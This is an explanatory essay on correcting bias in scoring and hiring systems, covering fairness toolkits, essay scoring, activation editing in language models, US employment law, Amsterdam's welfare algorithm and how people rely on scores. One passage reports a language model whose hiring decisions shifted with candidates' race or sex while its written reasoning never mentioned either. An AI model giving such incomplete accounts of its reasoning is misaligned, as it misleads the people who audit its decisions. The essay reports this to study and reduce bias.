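The objection is strongest where one person's gain doesn't depend on another's loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an imaginary lung cancer screening system that misses more cancers in Black patients than in White ones. Doctors could flag more Black patients for scans until the false alarms became unacceptable. If a gap remained, flagging fewer White patients could close it, but more of their cancers would go untreated and no Black patient would be better off.

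They also tested two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on examples from the toolkits' own guides. Both narrowed the gaps by raising the rate for the disadvantaged group and lowering it for the other. A developer could easily miss this, because fairness reports often give only the difference between the groups. Reporting each group's rate before and after the correction would show it.

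Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead, such as a rule that the system must detect at least 85% of cancers in every group. Lowering one group's rate does not help meet such a rule. When they tried a minimum selection rate on US census records, women's rate rose to the men's level without the men's rate falling. This reduced accuracy more than the standard method did, and they measured the loss on the training data, so its size on new people is uncertain.

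Minimum rates are harder to apply when places are limited. If the employer can interview only 880 people, reaching 0.80 means moving 12 places from group A to group B. The people who lose those places have a real complaint, but this isn't levelling down in the sense that matters most, because someone in group B gains each place. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified when it removes an entrenched privilege. They also cite a case of levelling down as a temporary protest, in which Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry.

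### What the comparisons found

Researchers have published many corrections but compared them poorly. Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected, 212 changed the training procedure, 123 changed the training data, and 56 changed the finished model or its outputs; some did more than one. Among the 324 that ran experiments, 77% used the same 1994 census data and 51% used the COMPAS data. The average publication used 2.7 datasets. Of the publications that proposed changes to the training data, 44% did not compare their method with any other correction. Hort and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

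*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) made a much better comparison than earlier studies, in which a new method might look good only because it started from a more accurate model or had to close less of the gap in error rates. Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on five large sets of US census records and other data, including a health survey. They removed the fairness adjustment from every model by choosing the cutoffs that made it most accurate. They then took the most accurate model and calculated the best group-specific cutoffs for each permitted gap in error rates. On every dataset, those cutoffs matched or beat all the other methods, within the margin of error.

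An organisation that wants equal error rates, has a sound target and may lawfully use separate cuts should therefore try separate cuts before anything more complicated. Similarly, a smaller study, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026), found that decision rules chosen after training gave a better combination of accuracy and equal pass rates than one method applied during training. But neither result settles what to do about essays, because Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, and separate cuts can't repair a score that ranks people wrongly within a group.

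In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) tried to change how the scoring engine represents essays. They built about 34,000 sets of three essays, each with one essay by a native English speaker, one by a learner with almost the same human score, and one with a clearly different score. Training moved the engine's internal representations of the two similarly scored essays closer together and pushed the third away. They then retrained the part of the engine that produces the score.

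The gap is how much more the engine underscored learners than native speakers, measured on essays that human readers had scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Gap | Agreement with readers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Learners' essays weighted about 6.5 times as heavily | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| Adversarial training | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| Matched essays | 0.062 | 0.756 |

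Matching cut the gap by 39.9% and raised agreement. The essays whose scores recovered most had long, complex sentences, which Fan and Yun think the original engine had misclassified as bad grammar.

The result is promising but hard to interpret. All the native speakers' essays came from one collection, while about two-thirds of the learners' essays came from another with its own scoring. Fan and Yun rescaled both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, but a 0.9 in one need not mean the same quality as a 0.9 in the other. Some of the original gap, and some of the improvement, may therefore reflect differences between the collections. The corrected engine also scored everyone about 0.03 too low, which an anchor set could fix. Fan and Yun do not report how much the gap narrowed because learners' scores rose and how much because native speakers' scores fell.

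### Instructions and internal edits for language models

A user can't easily retrain a language model, so the obvious correction is to tell it not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on real résumés under different names. With a simple hiring prompt, the instructions kept gaps in interview rates close to zero. When the prompt also included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

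In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, the decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either, so asking for reasons did not help to detect this bias.

Karvonen and Marks also tried removing the information inside the model. As a language model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran short invented scenarios through the model, averaged the activations for White-associated and Black-associated names, and took the difference as the direction that represents race. They did the same for sex. At every layer, they then moved each activation to the midpoint along that direction:

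edited activation = activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction.

If activations for White names average 4 along the race direction and those for Black names average 2, the midpoint is 3. The correction moves an activation at 4.5 to 3 along that direction and leaves its position in every other direction unchanged.

The edit reduced gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1, in four open models. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the direction using names. Three of the models lost about one percentage point or less on a general knowledge test, and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7.

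The edit is clearly the more reliable of the two, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an employer renting a commercial model doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and two sexes, and a knowledge test can't show whether the edited model still picks good employees. The models they tested are more than a year old. Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no bias in newer models, but they used short applications, so an employer should still test its full prompt, including the company description.

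### Does fairness cost accuracy?

If a model already makes the best possible use of its data, adding a requirement cannot make it more accurate. That is why the imaginary lender lost profit under every fairness rule. But this argument depends on two assumptions that are often false.

The original model may not be the best available. Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods produced more accurate models than ordinary training did, possibly because those methods used more computing power. In three of their five census tests, the most accurate underlying model came from a fairness method. The matched-essay engine was also both fairer and more accurate than the engine it replaced.

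The other assumption is that the target is right. Suppose supervisors had wrongly recorded some people in group B as unqualified, and 4 of the 12 "unqualified" people among the 20 extra passes can do the job. According to the employer's records, the extra passes would add four errors, when they would really remove four. With the Brazilian essay engine described earlier, removing suspect marks similarly lowered agreement with ordinary raters but raised agreement with experts.

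When a vendor says that making a model fairer reduces its accuracy, the organisation should ask which model the vendor started from and what it measured accuracy against. If the target is sound and the model is well trained, the loss is usually real, and the organisation has to decide whether to accept it.

### What US employment law allows

American employers mostly can't use the correction that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to race norming, in which the US Employment Service reported applicants' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group. The ban protects every group, so an employer couldn't lower the cutoff for group B to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

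Discarding a test after seeing the results is risky too. New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates would have earned promotion. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city, which lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An employer faces less legal risk if it compares assessments before any real candidate takes one. The law is less clear about using race or sex during training to build one formula that scores everyone the same way.

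Employers can search for a less discriminatory alternative, another procedure that meets their needs about as well but harms a group less. Under Title VII, a private plaintiff challenging a valid test can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt such an alternative.

A developer can train many models with different inputs and settings, discard those that predict job performance noticeably worse, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups. Every applicant then faces the same formula and cutoff. The developer must check the chosen model on new data, because the smallest gap among 1,000 models is probably partly due to chance.

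Changing the assessment can achieve more than changing the model. Suppose a written test and a work sample, in which applicants do a piece of the job, predict performance equally well. Group B averages one standard deviation below group A on the written test but only 0.2 below on the work sample. Scores follow bell curves, and the employer sets the cutoff so that 30% of group A pass.

| Assessment | Group B passes | Ratio |
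|---|---|---|
| Written test | 6.4% | 0.21 |
| Work sample | 23.4% | 0.78 |
| Average of both, if unrelated within each group | 8.5% | 0.28 |

Adding the work sample to the written test barely reduces the gap between the groups. Averaging two unrelated scores reduces the spread within each group, so the difference between the groups becomes larger relative to that spread. An employer might still prefer the average because it would probably predict performance better than either test alone, but the employer should calculate the gap in the combined score before claiming that the work sample has solved the problem.

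### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a biased system before using it on the public, and then tested whether the correction had worked. The experiment began in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). Biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people in the Dutch welfare system, and the city wanted to show that it could do better. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to help decide which social assistance applications needed closer examination.

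According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city trained the model on historical data and gave it 15 pieces of information about each application. The model looked for patterns associated with past applications that had required further investigation, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The register listed equal treatment as an advantage of the system and cited the city's own analysis of bias.

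People who knew the project disagreed about it from the start. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, told reporters that he saw a chance to improve efficiency and remove bias. Braun, Geiger and Guo report in *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* that Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, was astonished to learn of the plan in February 2023. He saw "unfixable problems" in using such an algorithm on real people.

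The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says that Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model's training data after early tests showed that the model wrongly singled out migrants and men. In a pilot on real applications, the post says, the revised model wrongly targeted Dutch nationals and women. The Pulitzer Center also reports bias against women in the pilot, but describes it as a bias that remained rather than a new one. The city scrapped the system.

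Reweighting for one characteristic can create a gap in another. Suppose the training records cover 100 migrants and 100 Dutch nationals, and half of each group are women. Staff investigated 40 migrants, 12 of them women, and 20 Dutch nationals, 18 of them women, so the investigation rate is 30% for both sexes. Reweighting by nationality counts each investigated migrant 0.75 times and each investigated Dutch national 1.5 times, and adjusts the weights of the other records so that each nationality still totals 100. Both nationalities then have a rate of 30%, but the rate becomes 33% for women and 26% for men.

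In Amsterdam, the live applicants may instead have differed from those in the old records, or chance may have produced some of the gaps in a short pilot. A developer can guard against the mechanism in the example by checking every group after each correction, including groups that showed no gap before. Only a trial on new applications can reveal the other problems, and it is useful only if the organisation is prepared to stop, as Amsterdam was. The city's caseworkers still have to choose which applications to investigate, and their choices need the same checks for bias.

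## How people use the scores they are given

Most of the systems described so far leave the final decision to a person. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, only picked out applications for an employee to examine. The person may follow the score, ignore it, or follow it more readily for some groups than for others, which is called selective reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output in place of one's own judgement, even when there are signs that it is wrong. Because people use scores in these different ways, the bias of the decision can differ from the bias of the score.

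### A fair score and an unfair decision

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two equally qualified groups apply to a company, and its software correctly recommends the best 400 in each group. Managers then decide whom to interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the software | 400 | 400 |
| Recommended, but rejected by a manager | 20 | 80 |
| Not recommended, but passed by a manager | 60 | 12 |
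| Interviewed | 440 | 332 |

The selection-rate ratio is 1 for the software and 0.75 for the managers. The company could easily miss the problem, because the managers followed the software for 91% of applicants and overrode it about as often for group A (8%) as for group B (9%). However, most of the overrides in group A helped the applicant, and most of those in group B did harm. In general,

gap in decisions = gap in recommendations + gap in net overrides,

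where net overrides are the applicants whom managers added minus those they removed, as a share of the group. Here they are +4% for group A and −6.8% for group B, which accounts for the whole gap of 10.8 percentage points.

Kaya and Bogers's *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose from lists of candidates with equal numbers of men and women. Gender bias shrank in some professions but persisted in others, where people had strong preferences.

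Human review can also reduce a bias in the software, but only to the extent that reviewers think for themselves. If they follow the software in a share f of cases, chosen without regard to group, and use their own judgement in the rest, then

gap in decisions = f × software's gap + (1 − f) × reviewers' own gap.

With a ten-point gap in the software, none in the reviewers' own judgement and f at 90%, nine points of the gap remain.

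### Choosing candidates with a biased assistant

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how far people follow biased hiring advice. They analysed 1,526 choices by 528 US residents recruited online. Each participant saw five résumés for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two others were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Names and membership of student and cultural associations signalled race, and all the candidates had men's names.

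Participants first chose without any recommendations. They then did three more rounds in random order, with balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The recommendations were simulated, but the researchers set the moderate bias by running real text-embedding models on the résumés. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Half of the 16 jobs were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper.

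Participants had to pick three people, so they nearly always chose a majority from one race. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured White candidates and how often participants did.

| Recommendations | Assistant, high-status jobs | Participants, high-status jobs | Assistant, low-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
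| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The 90% figure overstates how often people followed the assistant when its bias was blatant, because they would have favoured White candidates about half the time anyway. If participants followed the assistant in a share f of cases and otherwise chose as they did without it, then 49% + f × 51% = 90%, so f is about 80%. For moderate bias in high-status jobs, which is more realistic, the same calculation gives an f of about 100%, meaning that people hardly resisted it at all.

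The design made it easy to follow the assistant's advice. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could take the advice without choosing someone worse, and anyone who accepted both of the severely biased recommendations had already chosen a majority from one race. A manager who can see that the rejected candidate is better might resist more. Some participants were also not paying much attention. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original 2,300 rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds.

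Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates, rather than afterwards, appeared to make participants' choices less stereotyped. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words for high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. The shift away from racial stereotypes was as large as 13 percentage points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the overall effect depended on the status of the job, not on what the assistant recommended. The test may therefore have reduced stereotyping in general, but the experiment doesn't establish that it made people less likely to follow a biased assistant.

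Scepticism did not reliably protect people from biased recommendations. Participants who later said the recommendations were unimportant had changed their choices by about 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Wilson and colleagues note that these results come from an exploratory analysis. They also cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations they had noticed were biased.

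A human-AI team's bias depends on more than how biased the software is. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed people eight short biographies and asked them to find, for example, the four surgeons or the four paralegals. Some participants had help from a neural network and others from a simpler model that weighs individual words, but both groups saw the same screen layout. Without help, people identified female paralegals 9 points more often than male ones. The gap was 3 points with the neural network and 15 with the simpler model.

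People accepted the simpler model's mistakes more often than the neural network's. For surgeons, the rates were 81% and 65%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simpler model's reasoning may have been easier to follow, although participants saw only its recommendations. Some of the differences may be noise. The gap in favour of male surgeons was 13 points when people received random recommendations and 6 points when they had no help, even though random recommendations contain no information about gender.

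### Recruiters at Jobindex

The most encouraging result comes from Kaya and Bogers, who analysed 58,765 routine recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 23 people. Since 2023, software has first offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates to examine or skip. The search results hide names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

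The researchers divided the share of available women who made each list by the share of available men who did, so a ratio of 1 means women and men made the list at the same rate.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top picks, all jobs | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the software's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
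| Of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| Of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together produce fairer lists than either does alone. But recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the list, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed. The ratio varies by type of work, from 0.37 in telecommunications to 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters skipped the list more often for jobs where they would have contacted few women anyway, looking would seem to help even if it had no effect.

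The software's own lists suggest that this happened. By a rough calculation from the published averages, its top picks had a ratio of 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.68 for those where they didn't. For the full lists of 100, the ratios were 0.66 and 0.61. No recruiter had influenced these lists, so the two sets of jobs already differed by 0.03 to 0.05. The recruiters' results differed by 0.04. (The paper's text gives that difference as 0.063, but this is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813, which compares the later searches with the skipped jobs.)

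The evidence that recruiters improved on the software's list is stronger. For the same jobs, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top picks and 0.79 among the people recruiters chose from its list. The recruiters' later searches were more balanced still, perhaps because they were compensating for the list or had already taken many of the suitable men from it.

Hiding gender probably mattered too, because recruiters who can't see a candidate's gender can't easily trust the software more when it recommends men. But every recruiter worked with hidden names, so the study can't show how much this contributed. It also compares the candidates with everyone in the database, not with the people qualified for each job, and Jobindex doesn't know who was hired.

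### Judges and risk scores

Kentucky officials score defendants by adding up points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier missed hearing. As McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025), judges heard only whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the formula stayed the same, but a new law recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail.

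Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to the high-risk group. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. The paper's 2025 version accounts for this and attributes a 30% to 40% increase in lenient bail for defendants near the cutoff to the recommendation alone.

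Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime has made a visible mistake, and after 2011 the judge could point to the legislature. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learned nothing new from these people's label, which supports Albright's view that the recommendation did more than inform them. But judges may instead have been willing to carry out the legislature's policy, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

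The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants with the same score. It raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. The two groups had received lenient bail at similar rates before. These figures, from the 2024 version, include any effect of making judges consider the risk level.

Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, and three-quarters of the racial difference disappeared once Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded. For example, one judge might see 950 white and 50 Black defendants and raise the rate of lenient bail by 18 percentage points for both groups, while another sees 500 of each and raises it by 6 points. Across both judges, the rate would rise by an average of 13.9 points for white defendants and 7.1 for Black defendants. Neither judge treats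 the races differently, so checking each judge separately would not reveal the gap.

The law had a much smaller effect on who stayed in jail. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Following every recommendation would have raised it by 37 points. It is plausible that release changed less than bail, because some defendants can pay bail and would have gone home anyway.

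Virginia judges use risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. A 2019 working paper by Stevenson and Doleac found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, but that reoffending did not clearly fall. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), reports that judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had other aims. Youth, for example, often raises predicted risk but is also a traditional reason for mercy. Uneven reliance on the scores is therefore not always a fault, but a court should be able to explain it.

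Only a randomised trial can rule out the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. In one such trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a risk assessment in some cases but not in others, and preliminary results showed little overall effect on decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reviews qualitative research, based on interviews and observation, which found that court staff had mixed opinions of risk scores and that some used them much more than others.

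### Why the results differ

Differences in the task probably explain much of the variation in how people use scores. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had to choose among a handful of equally good candidates, so a recommendation was a convenient tiebreaker. Jobindex recruiters could reject the whole list and search for someone else. Judges have the defendant's criminal record and charge to consider, and many have firm views about both.

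The information people saw alongside the scores also differed. Race was visible in the hiring experiment, whereas Jobindex hid gender. In Kentucky, the risk label didn't show how close a case was to the cutoff. A score of 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high. After the law changed, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap had been 6.5 points before the change, partly because more of the defendants above the cutoff had earlier convictions for serious crimes.

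Incentives also differed. Online participants lost nothing by choosing badly, whereas recruiters see how many candidates respond well to their messages, and an elected judge may lose office over one notorious release. A recommendation to be lenient makes release less risky for the judge, but a score alone may not.

The order of human and machine judgement is a less likely explanation for the contrast between the two hiring studies, because people in both could see the software's choices before making their own. Unlike the people in the other study, the Jobindex recruiters could continue the search afterwards.

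Software can also influence a decision before anybody sees a score. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they kept the final say, but their software was defining job qualifications, writing interview criteria and summarising what candidates had said. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer and the recruiter then rejects her, the recruiter hasn't overridden anything, so a count of overrides would miss the software's influence. Interviewees also reported pressure from managers to use these tools and a loss of skill, especially among junior recruiters. Because the researchers chose people who already used generative AI, the interviews can't show how common these problems are.

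### Designing the review

The studies above directly test only a few of the choices open to an organisation.

| Choice | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Make a recommendation as well as giving a risk level | Tested in Kentucky, where it changed decisions, more for white defendants |
| Give an implicit association test first | Tested by Wilson and colleagues, with weak results |
| Hide names and gender | Used at Jobindex, but with no comparison group |
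| Judge before seeing the score | Recommended; neither hiring study compared the two orders |
| Show uncertainty | Recommended; the two hiring experiments showed none |
| Log overrides by group | Court records revealed a gap in Kentucky; the effect of logging itself is untested here |
| Give reviewers time and authority | Indirect evidence only |
| Offer appeals | Recommended |

When a reviewer judges first, she records a provisional decision before seeing the score, and may then change her mind. The score cannot influence her first decision, and the organisation can measure how much she relies on it. A reviewer who agrees with the score 91% of the time may be following it, or may have reached the same conclusions alone. A better measure of reliance is how often she switches when the score disagrees with her first decision, counted separately for each group. Doing this for every case uses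 up much of the time that the software was meant to save, so an organisation could require it for a random tenth of cases and compare the results with the rest.

A score should come with a plain statement of its likely error, such as "3, but trained readers would often give this essay a 2 or a 4", so that reviewers know where their own judgement is most useful. But scores for small groups are often less certain, so members of those groups may depend more on reviewers' discretion and be more exposed to any prejudice reviewers have. Whoever introduces these statements should check for this.

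The log should contain the score, the reviewer's first and final decisions, the reason for any change, and the software version. The applicant's group belongs in a separate file that reviewers can't see. An analyst should count upward and downward overrides separately, because the totals in the company example looked nearly equal. In that example, managers rejected 5% of recommended applicants in group A and 20% in group B. A sample of about 75 recommended applicants from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Given Kentucky's experience, the analyst should also compare offices and reviewers.

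Finding out whether overrides improve decisions is harder. A judge who detains more people will see fewer missed hearings, even if the judge chooses poorly whom to detain, so a fair comparison compares the judge's results with what the score alone would have achieved at the same release rate. This requires estimating what detained defendants would have done if released.

A reviewer who has an hour to get through 200 applications has 18 seconds for each and will mostly accept the software's answer. At Jobindex, women made up a larger share of the CVs that recruiters opened than of those they glanced at, and a still larger share of the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention explains this. It may, but recruiters were not randomly assigned more or less time, so something else could explain the pattern.

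Reviewers' authority to override a score depends on what happens when a decision goes wrong. Many organisations ask for a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the score, which makes accepting it easier and safer. It would be better to ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, and to treat a careless acceptance as seriously as a careless override. Reviewers also need the power to correct the record, as in the case of the amputee whose form listed no foot problems.

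An appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the score or the first decision and who reads the original work or file. The person appealing needs to know that software contributed to the decision, what information it used and how to correct that information. Even a good appeal process can widen a gap, because some people are more likely to use it. Suppose a test wrongly fails 100 people in each of two groups, 30 people in one group and 10 in the other appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The process corrects 24 mistakes in the first group and only 8 in the second. An exam board can reduce this difference by automatically rereading every paper just below the pass mark, so that pupils get a second reading whether or not their parents are confident enough to ask for one.
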